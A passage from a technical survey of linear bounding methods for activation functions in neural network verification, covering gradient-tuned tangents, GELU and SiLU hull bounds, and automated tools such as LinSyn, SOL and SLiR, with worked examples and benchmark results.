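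Their headline improvement of up to 251.28% comes from a tanh network of this kind, with three layers of 700 neurons, trained on MNIST. It is an increase in the standard deviation of the certified radius across images, from 0.0008 for DeepCert to 0.0027 for NeWise. The average radius rose by 171%, from 0.0016 to 0.0044. The average is the more useful number because a wider spread does not in itself mean that the verifier proves more, though Zhang and colleagues treat it as a sign that a verifier is more sensitive to the individual image.

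The gains mostly disappear when the weights have mixed signs. NeWise still had the largest average radius on 11 convolutional networks, but its lead over DeepCert was about 6% or less on ten of them and 36% on the other, an eight-layer network. On all nine fully connected networks, its average radius was 5% to 12% smaller than DeepCert's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are more likely to be monotonic because they reuse the same weights across a layer, but they did not test this explanation.

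### Tuning touching points by gradient

For deep networks with mixed weights, a verifier can start from sound lines and improve them step by step, as Lyu and colleagues do in FROWN, an extension of CROWN. They prove that, with the slopes held fixed, raising a lower line or lowering an upper line never loosens the final bound. Each slope therefore needs only its tightest valid intercept, which leaves one free parameter per line. FROWN uses the tangent point as this parameter and keeps the chord where it is the tightest line.

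Each touching point has a valid interval, which runs from d\* to u for an upper tangent on a range like [−2, 2]. After each gradient step, FROWN moves any point that has left its interval back to the nearest end, so every intermediate result is sound and the search can stop at any time.

FROWN also chooses a new set of lines for each neuron whose range it computes, whereas CROWN uses the same lines throughout. Lyu and colleagues prove that replacing a line with a tighter one, in their sense, never loosens a bound if all computations share the same lines. Without this sharing, the replacement sometimes loosens a bound, because back-substitution can in effect use a line at values outside the neuron's input range, where the new line may be looser than the old one.

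Lyu and colleagues measured the certified radius on networks for diagnosing faults in electric drives, with 20 neurons per layer, and on CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer:

| Network | CROWN | FROWN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive diagnosis, 12 layers, sigmoid | 0.0782 | 0.1510 | 93% |
| Drive diagnosis, 12 layers, ReLU | 0.1996 | 0.2496 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers, sigmoid | 0.0024 | 0.0033 | 38% |
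| CIFAR-10, 8 layers, ReLU | 0.0087 | 0.0094 | 9% |

Sigmoid networks gained much more than ReLU networks of the same size, and deeper networks generally gained more than shallow ones. Lyu and colleagues also tried a linear-programming solver with up to three fixed lines on each side of the sigmoid. On a five-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, the solver took 1,319 seconds per image and certified a radius of 0.0177. FROWN, with one tuned line on each side, took 13 seconds and certified a radius of 0.0186.

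α,β-CROWN includes a similar gradient search, known as α-CROWN. Shi and colleagues report results with and without tuning on eight MNIST networks, using 100 images for each. On the four sigmoid networks, untuned CROWN verified 230 of the 400 cases and the tuned version 289. On the four tanh networks the count rose from 141 to 264. Splitting ranges as well raised the totals to 308 and 277, so on these networks tuning contributed more than splitting did. On four sigmoid networks for CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues kept only cases in which untuned CROWN had failed. Tuned bounds proved 126 of those 400.

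### From slope to intercept

A verifier can also tune the slope instead of the touching point. The method α-sig, from *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, computes the matching intercept with an explicit formula. The sigmoid's slope at x is 1/(2 cosh x + 2), so a tangent with slope α touches the curve at d or −d, where

d = arccosh(1/(2α) − 1).

The upper line touches at d and the lower line at −d, which gives the intercepts

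β_upper = σ(d) − αd and β_lower = σ(−d) + αd.

For α = 0.204, this gives d = 0.917 and β_upper = 0.527, the steep upper line from the example. DeepCert solves the same equation once per neuron to place its parallel tangent. α-sig makes this calculation part of the function that its gradient search differentiates, so the search adjusts only the slopes.

The input range limits each slope. The upper line's smallest slope is σ′(u). On a range such as [−2, 2], its largest slope is that of the line that starts at the left end of the curve and is tangent to it further right. The flat and steep lines are the two extremes of a continuous family. In the two-neuron example, the best mixture takes the lower line for σ(z₁) from one extreme and the upper line for σ(z₂) from the other.

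If the chord is a valid upper bound, the upper line stays fixed. The printed condition for this case compares the ends of the input range when it should compare the sigmoid's values at those ends. It can never hold, because the sigmoid's slope is at most ¼. The correct condition is k ≤ σ′(u), where k is the chord's slope.

Better slopes cannot make up for loose input ranges. On [−4, 4], the steepest valid tangents are 0.20 apart, nearly four times as far apart as on [−2, 2]. If the input is unbounded, the best linear bounds are the constants 0 and 1.

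The published experiments show the same dependence. They compare α-sig with α-CROWN on random networks with four sigmoid layers of 5 to 1,000 neurons. Each method had 300 gradient steps to raise a lower bound on the sum of the outputs. α-sig took its input ranges from interval arithmetic, which carries forward only each neuron's smallest and largest values and is usually looser than back-substitution.

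In the test with large random weights, α-sig gave better bounds than α-CROWN on all 20 networks with 50 or more neurons per layer, but only by 0.1% to 1.3%. On smaller networks, its bounds ranged from 33% worse to 28% better. In a second test, which also included smaller weights, α-CROWN's better ranges made its bounds up to 32% better on the smallest networks. The main benefit of α-sig was speed. It took 0.1 seconds on the smallest networks, compared with 37 for α-CROWN, and 10 seconds on the largest, compared with 83. Kern and colleagues' 2026 method extends tunable lines from the sigmoid to general activation functions.

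### Automated configuration

Gradient methods adjust every neuron separately, whereas König, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, tune the procedure that places the tangents. For an upper line, the procedure starts at a touching point between 0.01 and 2 and multiplies it by a factor between 1.01 and 3 until the tangent is valid. On [−2, 2], with a start of 0.5 and a factor of 1.5, it tries 0.75 and then 1.125, which is the first valid point. The procedure for lower lines is the mirror image.

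All neurons share the same start and factor, but their touching points differ because their input ranges differ. A general-purpose configuration tool called SMAC chooses the start and factor. It runs the verifier with one setting, records the lower bound on the network's output, and fits a statistical model that it uses to choose the next setting. König and colleagues allow 150 trials for each image, so the method needs up to 150 bound computations per property.

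They tested it on 16 combinations of network and perturbation size, with 100 images each, and report that the lower bound improved by 25% on average. Much of this improvement comes from one combination, where the average bound rose from −15.611 to −5.506. They count that as 184% because they divide by the new bound. Dividing by the old one would give 65%. The median improvement across combinations is 12%.

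Most of the improved bounds remained negative, so the number of certified cases rose only from 252 to 260 out of 1,600. For sigmoid networks the baseline already included α-CROWN's gradient search, while for tanh networks it used no tuning. Using two shared numbers could give better bounds than a separate gradient search for each neuron, which suggests that the search often stops well short of the best lines.

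## Bounding GELU, SiLU and other functions that fall and then rise

GELU, SiLU and Mish look like smoothed versions of ReLU. Each multiplies the input by a gate, a factor that rises from 0 to 1 as the input grows:

- GELU(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x
- SiLU(x) = xσ(x), also known as Swish
- Mish(x) = x tanh(ln(1 + eˣ))

According to Kern and colleagues, GPT, BERT and Vision Transformers use GELU, while LLaMA and most versions of the object detector YOLOv7 use Swish or a variant of it. An earlier detector, YOLOv4, uses Mish.

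For large positive inputs the gate is close to 1, so all three functions are close to x. For negative inputs they are negative but approach zero as the input goes to minus infinity. Each function therefore has a lowest point at some negative input. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) uses this argument to prove that SiLU has a minimum.

The second derivative shows where the curve bends each way. With φ for the normal density, GELU has

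GELU′(x) = Φ(x) + xφ(x) and GELU″(x) = (2 − x²)φ(x).

The density is always positive, so GELU is convex between −√2 and √2 and concave outside. SiLU and Mish have the same pattern with different numbers:

| Function | Minimum | Inflection points | Slope at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | −0.170 at x = −0.752 | −1.414 and 1.414 | 0.5 |
| SiLU | −0.278 at x = −1.278 | −2.399 and 2.399 | 0.5 |
| Mish | −0.309 at x = −1.192 | −2.256 and 1.491 | 0.6 |

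GELU also has the symmetry GELU(−x) = GELU(x) − x. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) use it in a proof in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, which bounds the inputs of activation functions in networks that run on encrypted data. SiLU has the same symmetry because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), but Mish does not.

### Where the rules for S-shaped functions fail

A verifier that reuses its sigmoid code for GELU can produce false bounds in several ways. The simplest error is to take the output range from the function's values at the ends of the input range. This works for sigmoid, which is increasing, but GELU can reach its minimum between the ends. On [−4, 1] its end values are −0.0001 and 0.841, while its minimum is −0.170. Using the end values as the output range may make the ranges in the next layer too narrow.

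DeepPoly's rule for sigmoid fails too, because it relies on the curve being flattest at one end of the range. On [−2, 2], the smaller of GELU's two endpoint slopes is −0.085, but GELU falls more steeply just inside the range. DeepPoly's lower line is not a valid bound because at x = −0.75 it is at −0.152, above GELU's value of −0.170.

The sigmoid chord tests require a curve that is convex first and then concave. To the left of zero, GELU is concave first and then convex. On [−3, −0.5] the chord has slope −0.060, and GELU's slopes at the two ends are −0.012 and 0.133. Both are larger than the chord's slope, so the chord passes the tests for both an upper and a lower bound. It is neither, because GELU is above the chord at x = −2 and below it at x = −0.75.

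### The convex hull of the graph

The convex hull of a function's graph over [l, u] is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. In all of these cases, a line is a valid upper bound exactly when it never goes below the hull's upper boundary over [l, u], and a valid lower bound exactly when it never goes above the lower boundary.

Each boundary consists of straight edges and sections of the curve. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], the upper boundary is straight from x = −2 to x = 0.917 and then follows the curve. The best upper lines are the line along the straight edge and the tangents to the curve further right. These lines form the family from d\* to u found earlier.

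No other line is worth considering for a smooth function. In their work on shifted lines, Kern and colleagues prove that any upper line steeper than every part of the upper boundary is worse than a line with the boundary's largest slope. The second line is lower everywhere except possibly at the left end of the range. The same holds for slopes that are too small, and for lower lines. If the boundary is a single edge, as it is above a convex function, only the chord remains, so there is no slope to tune.

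Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber (2022), in *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions*, derived these boundaries for GELU and SiLU. They call the lower boundary the convex envelope and the upper the concave envelope. They derived them for global optimization, for example in chemical process design, where a solver can use the whole curved boundary. Back-substitution needs a single line on each side, so a verifier has to choose one tangent or edge for each.

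### Lines for each position of the range

For GELU, the hull gives the following lines:

| Input range | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| Inside [−√2, √2] | chord | tangent at any point |
| Entirely left of −√2 or right of √2 | tangent at any point | chord |
| Crosses zero and extends beyond −√2, √2 or both | chord | tangent on the convex part, within limits |
| Right of zero, containing √2 | as for a sigmoid | as for a sigmoid |
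| Left of zero, containing −√2 | mirror image of the row above | mirror image of the row above |

For a range [l, u] that crosses zero, the chord is always a valid upper bound. Its slope is positive because GELU is negative at l and positive at u, and less than 1 because GELU(u) < u and GELU(l) > l. If l < −√2, the curve falls from l to −√2 while the chord rises, so the curve stays below the chord there. If u > √2, the curve's slope is greater than 1 from √2 to u, so it rises faster than the chord and is below it until they meet at u. On the convex part in between, the curve cannot rise above the chord because it is on or below the chord at both ends. The same argument works for SiLU and Mish.

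The lower line is a tangent, and the tangent at zero is valid on any range. The gate increases with x, so x times the gate is never less than x times the gate's value at zero. This gives the lower bound 0.5x for GELU and SiLU, and 0.6x for Mish.

All tangents that touch GELU between −0.752 and 0.752 are global lower bounds. Their slopes range from 0, for the horizontal line at the minimum, −0.170, to 1, for the line x − 0.170, which is valid by symmetry. The lower lines αx for ReLU have the same range of slopes, but the GELU lines also need a small negative constant unless they touch at zero.

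A range on one side of zero contains at most one inflection point. To the right of zero GELU is convex and then concave, so the slope tests and the tangent search for the sigmoid apply, with the search starting at √2. To the left of zero the verifier can use the symmetry. If ay + b is an upper bound on GELU over [−u, −l], then

(1 − a)x + b

is an upper bound over [l, u], and lower bounds convert in the same way.

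The range [−3, −0.5], where the sigmoid tests went wrong, becomes [0.5, 3]. There the chord's slope is 1.060 and the end slopes are 0.867 and 1.012, so both lines are tangents through the opposite endpoints. The upper one touches at 2.11 and the lower one at 0.98. Converting them back and rounding outwards gives

−0.077x − 0.236 ≤ GELU(x) ≤ −0.073x − 0.190.

Both lines slope downwards, and they are less than 0.06 apart across the range. The same conversion works for SiLU. Mish lacks this symmetry, so the verifier must reverse the slope tests instead. When the curve is concave and then convex, the chord is an upper bound exactly when its slope is at least the curve's slope at l, and a lower bound exactly when it is at least the curve's slope at u.

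### GELU on [−2, 2]

This range contains both inflection points. GELU is −0.0455 at the left end and 1.9545 at the right, so the chord has slope 0.5. With the tangent at zero as the lower line, the bounds are

0.5x ≤ GELU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.9545.

Lowering the upper intercept to 0.954 would put the line slightly below the curve at both ends. On the same range, the ReLU chord is 0.5x + 1, and SiLU has the lower bound 0.5x and the upper bound 0.5x + 0.762.

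The lower line 0.5x gives the smallest area between line and curve because it touches the curve at the midpoint of the range, but it is 0.95 too low at x = −2. Moving the touching point left to −1.18 gives the line −0.116x − 0.277, which meets the curve at x = −2 but is 2.46 too low at x = 2. The mirror-image line touches at 1.18 and has slope 1.116. Every tangent that touches the curve between −1.18 and 1.18 is a valid lower bound.

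A lower line with slope 1.2 is never worth using here. The highest valid line with that slope is 1.2x − 0.446, which passes through the right end of the curve. The line with slope 1.116 passes through the same point and is higher everywhere else in the range.

### A tangent search on [−4, 1]

On this range the upper line is again the chord, 0.1683x + 0.6731. The right end lies in the convex part, so the lower line may touch the curve as far right as x = 1. The left end lies in the concave part and limits how far left the touching point can go. The limit α is the point whose tangent passes exactly through the left end of the curve:

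GELU(α) − GELU(−4) = GELU′(α)(α + 4).

The equation also has the useless solution α = −4, so the verifier must search only the convex part. It can start with the interval from −√2 to −0.752. The tangent at −√2 is too high at the left end because the curve is concave to the left of −√2. The tangent at −0.752 is the horizontal line at the minimum, which is always valid.

Bisection first tries −1.083 and then −0.918. At x = −4, the tangents at these points have heights 0.144 and 0.023, both above GELU's value of −0.0001. The third point, −0.835, gives −0.063, which is low enough. The search converges to α = −0.894, and as with the sigmoid, the verifier keeps the valid endpoint of the final interval.

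The choice among the valid tangents makes a large difference:

| Touching point | Lower line | Height at x = −4 | Height at x = 1 | Area below the chord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.894 | −0.053x − 0.214 | −0.000 | −0.267 | 2.77 |
| −0.752 | −0.170 | −0.170 | −0.170 | 2.95 |
| 0 | 0.5x | −2.000 | 0.500 | 5.85 |
| 1 | 1.083x − 0.242 | −4.575 | 0.841 | 11.44 |

The tangent through the left end gives the smallest area, but the tangent at 1 is exact at the right end. As with the sigmoid, the best choice depends on the rest of the network.

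### Tunable touching points in GenBaB

For this reason, Shi and colleagues make the touching point adjustable in GenBaB, their extension of α,β-CROWN to general nonlinear functions. When the range crosses zero, GenBaB fixes the upper line as the chord. For the lower line, it uses binary search to find two limits on the touching point, one where the tangent passes through the left end of the curve and one where it passes through the right end. Gradient descent can then move the touching point anywhere between them. If an end of the range already lies in the convex part, that end is the limit.

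The interval always contains zero, so it is never empty. As the touching point moves right along the convex part, the tangent's height at l falls and its height at u rises. Since the tangent must not exceed the function at either end, the condition at l rules out only touching points too far left, and the condition at u only those too far right.

When the range lies on one side of zero, GenBaB tunes the tangent as it does for an S-shaped function. Without splitting, the tuned bounds proved 104 of 300 test cases on GELU networks, all of which plain CROWN had failed to prove.

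A gradient search also depends on its starting lines. Kern and colleagues found that, on some GELU ranges, α-CROWN's hand-written rules start with lines that have more area between them than necessary. The limits keep these lines sound, but the search has more to improve.

### Bell-shaped curves and sine

The derivative of tanh, 1 − tanh²(x), is bell-shaped and has the opposite curvature to GELU. It is concave between −0.658 and 0.658 and convex outside. A verifier needs bounds on it when the property involves a network's derivatives, as in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025). Control barrier functions are used to prove that a controller keeps a system within a safe region. On ranges where the curve is convex, the paper uses the chord as the upper line and the tangent parallel to it as the lower line.

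For ranges that include the peak, the upper and lower lines swap roles compared with GELU, but the chord is no longer always a valid lower bound. On [−1, 5] its slope is −0.070, while the curve is almost flat at the right end. At x = 3 the chord is at 0.14 and the curve is at 0.01, so the verifier has to use a tangent to the right-hand tail instead.

Sine has infinitely many inflection points, but the hull still gives simple bounds. Shi and colleagues first check whether the chord is a valid upper or lower bound. If sine is monotone on the range and has at most one inflection point there, they treat it as S-shaped. On longer ranges, the lower line can touch the curve near the first trough, with a negative slope, or near the last trough, with a positive slope.

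On the range from π/2 to 9π/2, or about 1.57 to 14.14, the sine equals 1 at both ends, so the upper line is the constant 1. The curve has troughs at 4.71 and 11.00. The lower line can start as the tangent through the left end of the curve, which touches at 3.90 with slope −0.725. As the touching point moves right to the first trough, the line turns until it is horizontal at −1. That horizontal line also touches the second trough, so the touching point can jump there without changing the bound and then continue to 11.81, where the tangent has slope 0.725 and passes through the right end of the curve.

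GenBaB describes this family with one parameter. It shifts the touching points near the two troughs by multiples of 2π so that they form a single interval, here from 3.90 to 5.52. The line is horizontal when the touching point is 4.71. The bound changes continuously across that point, so gradient descent can move from one trough to the other. The upper line uses the same construction with peaks instead of troughs.

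## Generating bounds automatically for any one-variable function

GELU needed a table of cases, and a verifier that relies on such tables needs a new one for every new activation function. One formula can replace them. Suppose the verifier has settled on a slope m for the upper line. The line mx + b never goes below f on [l, u] exactly when b is at least f(x) − mx at every x in the range, so the smallest sound intercept is

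b(m) = max over x in [l, u] of [f(x) − mx].

The lower line takes the corresponding minimum. The formula needs no information about curvature or inflection points. When m is the chord's slope, the formula returns the chord if it is a valid upper bound, and if the chord cuts through the curve, the formula raises it just enough to make it valid.

The verifier still has to choose m and bound the maximum safely. Sampling alone does not give a safe bound, because the largest sampled value can be below the true maximum, and a line with that intercept may then go below the curve between two samples. For the same reason, checking a line at selected points, as König and colleagues do with their candidate tangents, does not prove that the line bounds an arbitrary function. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose m and how they make the intercept safe.

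### What decomposition costs

Without such a method, a verifier can fall back on *decomposition*, which splits the function into elementary operations and bounds each one separately. The bound-propagation library auto_LiRPA works this way. Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, give the example of SiLU on [−1.5, 5.5]. The library first bounds the sigmoid by two lines and then bounds the product of x and the sigmoid. The result is

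−0.15x − 0.495 ≤ SiLU(x) ≤ 0.825x + 0.96.

At x = 5.5, the lower line is −1.32, while SiLU is 5.48. The product bound is loose because it largely ignores that both factors depend on the same x. When SiLU is bounded as a single function, the lower line that gives the smallest area is about 1.063x − 0.370, which is exact at the right end. This line and the chord enclose an area of 5.9, compared with 23.8 for the decomposed bounds.

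### LinSyn: fit a line, shift it, prove it

LinSyn bounds the whole function in three steps. It samples the function at evenly spaced points and uses linear programming to find the line with the least area under it that is on or above all the samples. A local optimizer then estimates how far the curve rises above this line between samples, and LinSyn raises the line by that amount plus a small margin. Finally, dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers, must prove that no input in the range violates the bound.

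Paulsen and Wang's example is the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5] with samples at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75. The area under a line depends only on its height at the midpoint, 1.25, so the best line passes through the samples on either side of the midpoint, at 0.25 and 1.5, and is 0.204x + 0.511. The sigmoid rises above this line by up to 0.016, near x = 0.91, so shifting it up gives 0.204x + 0.528, rounded upwards. The paper prints a different solution, 0.104x + 0.649, which is below the sigmoid at two of the four samples.

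dReal evaluates the formula with interval arithmetic and splits the range until it has settled every piece. It works with a small tolerance, here 10⁻⁷, which can make it reject a valid line but not accept a false one. After a rejection, LinSyn raises the line by another 10⁻⁶ and tries again. A pair of bounds typically takes less than a hundredth of a second.

Paulsen and Wang compared LinSyn with auto_LiRPA's decomposition on image classifiers. On MNIST, LinSyn certified 76% of images for SiLU and 72% for GELU, compared with 34% and 1% for auto_LiRPA. On CIFAR-10, it certified 35% for SiLU and 31% for GELU, compared with 3% and 0%. LinSyn was slower because it runs its solvers for every neuron, and the MNIST networks have 2,608 neurons. It took 796 seconds on the SiLU network, compared with 15 for auto_LiRPA. LinSyn also accepts functions of several variables, such as the products inside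 an LSTM.

### Preparing the lines in advance

Running a solver for every neuron repeats much of the same work. In a second paper, *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations for Neural Network Verification* (2022), Paulsen and Wang move the solver to a preparatory stage that runs once per activation function. This stage produces a program that takes l and u and immediately returns a line.

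Paulsen and Wang treat each range with both ends between −10 and 10 as a point (l, u) in a plane, which they divide into squares with sides of 0.25. They assign each square one of two templates, a chord or a tangent, with a fixed shift added. The chord's slope follows directly from l and u. For the tangent, either a linear regression or a neural network with 50 hidden neurons predicts the touching point. The model is trained on lines from the same sampling and linear programming that LinSyn uses. They predict the touching point because, unlike the slope, it varies almost linearly with l and u.

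A poor prediction cannot make the bound unsound, because the bound is shifted by a guaranteed limit on the violation. The global optimizer IbexOpt computes this limit for each square, over all the ranges in the square. This proof step took 5 to 17 hours of processor time per function. Afterwards, analyzing the MNIST network with SiLU took 195 seconds and certified 74% of the images, slightly fewer than LinSyn.

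The shared shift is also the method's main weakness, because one badly fitted range loosens the bounds for every range in its square. Kern and colleagues show examples for Mish in which this shift, or a badly predicted touching point, makes the upper line much too high. If a range extends beyond [−10, 10], the tool uses much looser interval bounds instead of the templates.

### SOL: lines close to the least possible area

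Biktairov and Deshmukh (2023), in *SOL*, construct lines whose area is provably within a chosen tolerance of the least possible. They start from the fact that an upper line has the least area if and only if, at the midpoint of the range, it meets the upper boundary of the convex hull of the function's graph. For the sigmoid, this gives the same least-area tangents as before on [1, 3] and [−2, 2].

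SOL divides the range into cells and finds the best line above the function's values at their centers. It then uses a *Lipschitz constant*, a number L₁ that the function's steepness never exceeds. Within a cell that extends δ to either side of its center, the curve can rise and the line can fall by at most L₁δ each, so a line that is at least 2L₁δ above the curve at the center stays above it throughout the cell.

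This test is wasteful where the line touches the curve, because the gap there is zero and only very small cells would do. SOL therefore has a second test for functions whose slope changes at a rate of at most L₂. With c for the cell's center, the required gap is

|f′(c) − m|δ + ½L₂δ².

For the sigmoid, L₁ is 0.25 and L₂ is about 0.096. With δ = 0.1, the first test requires a gap of 0.05. The second test requires only 0.0005 where the line is parallel to the curve.

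If the gap is too small in some cell, SOL can make the line sound by raising it by the shortfall. It splits the cells with large shortfalls and solves the problem again until the remaining shift is within the tolerance. The guarantee follows because the line before the shift satisfies fewer constraints than a sound line, so its area is at most the best area, while the shifted line is sound, so its area is at least the best area. These two areas differ only by the shift times the width of the range.

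In a benchmark with randomly chosen ranges for GELU, SiLU and a third function, SOL's lines at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ were ten times closer to the optimum than LinSyn's and took a third of the time to compute. But the verifier could prove little more with them. On MNIST, it certified 73% of the images for GELU with SOL and 72% with LinSyn, and 76% for SiLU with either. Biktairov and Deshmukh report that tightening the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ improved the final output bounds by a fraction of 1%. On these networks, further reducing the area at each neuron could improve the results very little, so proving more required choosing lines by their effect on the output.

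### SLiR: a sound intercept for every slope

A gradient search changes the slopes many times, and LinSyn, the templates and SOL would each need a new soundness argument after every change. SLiR (Kern et al., June 2026) avoids this by computing b(m) directly for each new slope.

The maximum of f(x) − mx lies either at an end of the range or at an interior point where f′(x) = m. If there is a formula for those points, SLiR only has to evaluate a few candidates. For the sigmoid, this is the equation that DeepCert solves to place its parallel tangent. With s = σ(x), it reads s(1 − s) = m, and SLiR keeps both solutions:

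s = ½ ± √(¼ − m), x = ln[s/(1 − s)],

for slopes from just above 0 to ¼. On [−2, 2] with m = 0.15, there are four candidates:

| x | −2 | −1.491 | 1.491 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) − 0.15x | 0.419 | 0.407 | 0.593 | 0.581 |

The largest value is the upper intercept and the smallest is the lower one, so

0.15x + 0.407 ≤ σ(x) ≤ 0.15x + 0.593.

DeepCert must first establish that its tangent is valid, whereas here the two end values take care of that.

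For tanh, let t = tanh(x). The condition 1 − t² = m gives t = ±√(1 − m) and x = artanh(t). The main text of the SLiR paper misprints artanh as arctan, although its appendix has the correct function. Using arctan would produce false bounds. On [0, 3] with m = 0.19, the correct point is 1.472 and the intercept is 0.620. With arctan, the point would be 0.733 and the intercept 0.486, so the line would be 0.134 below the curve at x = 1.472.

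Other functions have even simpler formulas. The exponential has slope m at ln m, and the square root has slope m at 1/(4m²). For a piecewise-linear function, it is enough to check the ends of the range and the kinks. Sine has slope m at infinitely many points, but Kern and colleagues show that at most two inside the range need checking when m is not zero.

### Envelopes and Lipschitz search

For GELU, SiLU and Mish, the equation f′(x) = m has no closed-form solution, so SLiR replaces f with two piecewise-linear functions, one never below it and one never above it. It builds them before the gradient search begins and uses them for every slope m the search tries. On each piece, either function minus mx is linear, so its largest value is at an end of the piece.

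To build an envelope, SLiR divides the inputs into the longest segments it can on which a chord stays within about 10⁻⁴ of the curve. This step does not have to be sound, so ordinary numerical routines are good enough. SLiR then shifts each chord by a guaranteed bound on its error. The shifted pieces may not join up, but the envelope is still sound. One pair of envelopes serves a whole layer, so the number of proofs depends on the number of segments, not neurons.

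The guaranteed bound comes from a search method that Piyavskii published in 1972. It uses a Lipschitz constant L to limit how far a curve can fall between two known values. For example, the method can bound the minimum of SiLU on [−2, 0], which is the intercept of a horizontal lower line. SiLU's slope there is between −0.091 and 0.5, so L = 0.5. The end values are −0.238 and 0. The curve stays above two lines that start at these end values and fall toward the middle of the interval at a rate of 0.5. The lines meet at (−1.238, −0.619), so the minimum cannot be lower than −0.619.

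The search next evaluates SiLU at x = −1.238 and gets −0.278. Repeating the construction on each side gives two new meeting points, both at a height of −0.449. This raises the guaranteed bound from −0.619 to −0.449, while the true minimum is −0.278. The search always continues at the lowest meeting point. It can stop at any time with a sound bound, and SLiR stops it when the bound is within 10⁻⁴ of the curve or after 1,000 rounds.

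Kern and colleagues improve the method in two ways. First, they use separate Lipschitz constants for different parts of the range. In the example, SiLU's steepness to the left of −1.238 never exceeds 0.091, and using this constant raises the meeting point on that side from −0.449 to −0.293.

The second improvement applies when the chord is not horizontal and the search has to bound f(x) − γx, where γ is the chord's slope. The usual Lipschitz constant for this function is L + |γ|, but γx is known exactly, so only f needs a Lipschitz bound. With L = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, the usual lines fall at a rate of 0.8 from both ends, while the improved line from the right end falls at 0.2.

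### Keeping the slopes in a useful range

SLiR can find a sound intercept for any slope. As with GELU, however, slopes outside the range found on the convex hull's boundary are never worth using, so SLiR searches only this range, which it estimates from sampled points. An error in this estimate can make the bounds less precise but not unsound.

The useful slopes may form a very narrow interval. In one example, for the function LogLog(x) = 1 − exp(−eˣ), they run from 0.0571 to 0.1248, so an ordinary gradient step can jump from one end to the other. SLiR instead tunes an unrestricted parameter θ and computes the slope as

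m = m_min + (m_max − m_min)σ(θ).

The starting slopes come from a separate gradient search that minimizes the area between the lines. To convert a starting slope into θ, the correct formula is

θ = ln[(m − m_min)/(m_max − m)].

The paper prints m_max − m_min as the denominator. With that denominator, a search meant to start in the middle of the interval would start a third of the way along it, though the bounds would still be sound.

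### How much SLiR proves

Kern and colleagues tested SLiR on Paulsen and Wang's convolutional networks, with 100 images per network and misclassified images left out. Each pixel could change by up to 8/255 on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10. SLiR and α-CROWN each had 20 gradient steps for every lower and upper output bound. The activation functions included LiSHT, which is x tanh(x), and AtanSq, which is arctan(x)² − x. The second column of the MNIST results counts the images for which an attack found no counterexample, so no verifier could prove more:

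| Activation | No attack found | SOL | Templates | α-CROWN, tuned | SLiR, untuned | SLiR, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 73 | 70 | 70 | 72 | 75 |
| SiLU | 86 | 76 | 74 | 47 | 76 | 76 |
| Mish | 92 | – | 28 | 6 | 63 | 66 |
| LiSHT | 95 | – | 11 | 9 | 81 | 86 |
| AtanSq | 88 | – | 16 | 3 | 18 | 25 |
| LogLog | 85 | 24 | – | failed | 23 | 32 |

The paper's claim of up to 7.8 times more verified properties comes from LiSHT, where SLiR proved 86 cases and the best earlier tool proved 11. Tuning accounts for little of this gain, because SLiR's untuned lines already proved 81. The comparison leaves out SOL and LinSyn, whose available versions do not support LiSHT. SOL's method needs only a Lipschitz constant, and the area between its lines is nearly the smallest possible, so it would probably have come much closer to SLiR than the templates did.

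On the three functions that SOL supports, tuned SLiR proved two more cases for GELU, eight more for LogLog and no more for SiLU. SLiR's lead over α-CROWN on SiLU, 76 to 47, is mainly due to α-CROWN decomposing the function. For GELU, α-CROWN has hand-made lines, and the difference is only five cases.

The CIFAR-10 gains over earlier synthesis tools were small. SLiR proved 21 cases for GELU and 28 for LogLog, in both instances one more than SOL. For SiLU it proved 23, one fewer than SOL. No tool proved any case for LiSHT. Kern and colleagues suggest that the neurons' input ranges may have been narrower on these networks, which would leave less room to adjust the slopes.

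SLiR also roughly matches hand-made bounds on sigmoid and tanh. On networks with six layers of 500 neurons, the version with exact critical points proved 33 sigmoid cases and 21 tanh cases, while α-CROWN proved 33 and 20. It also proved 64 cases on an ELU network that α-CROWN did not support. With envelopes instead of exact critical points, the sigmoid count fell to 31, and the tuned tanh run took 11,364 seconds, up from 4,953.

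SLiR's untuned bounds are slow to compute because it has to build the envelopes and search for its first slopes. On the MNIST networks in the table, this step took 19 to 123 times as long as computing untuned bounds with α-CROWN. Tuning takes much longer than this step, so the total times differed less. In total, SLiR took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as α-CROWN on four of the functions and less than half as long on Mish. α-CROWN decomposes Mish into a long chain of operations, which makes the network deeper.

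An ablation study on the six MNIST networks shows which parts of SLiR matter. Adding up the proved cases gives these totals:

| Version of SLiR | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 333 | 360 |
| Standard Piyavskii search | 331 | 356 |
| Only the improved envelope | 333 | 359 |
| Only local Lipschitz constants | 331 | 357 |
| Slopes limited only by the function's own slopes | 326 | 340 |
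| Slopes tuned directly, without θ | 333 | 346 |

The refinements to the Lipschitz search added only four cases. Limiting the slopes to the hull and tuning θ helped more. Without θ, tuning gained 13 cases instead of 27, and most of the loss was on LogLog, which has a narrow range of useful slopes.

### Taylor bounds and piecewise-linear relations

Taylor's theorem offers another way to bound the intercept. Around a point x₀ in the range,

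f(x) = f(x₀) + f′(x₀)(x − x₀) + r(x)(x − x₀)²,

where r(x) stays within some interval. The first two terms are the tangent at x₀, and the largest possible value of the last term is a safe upward shift. The classical method takes half the range of the second derivative as the interval for r. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2] with x₀ = 0, this gives ±0.0482. Multiplying by 2² gives a shift of 0.193 and the upper line 0.25x + 0.693.

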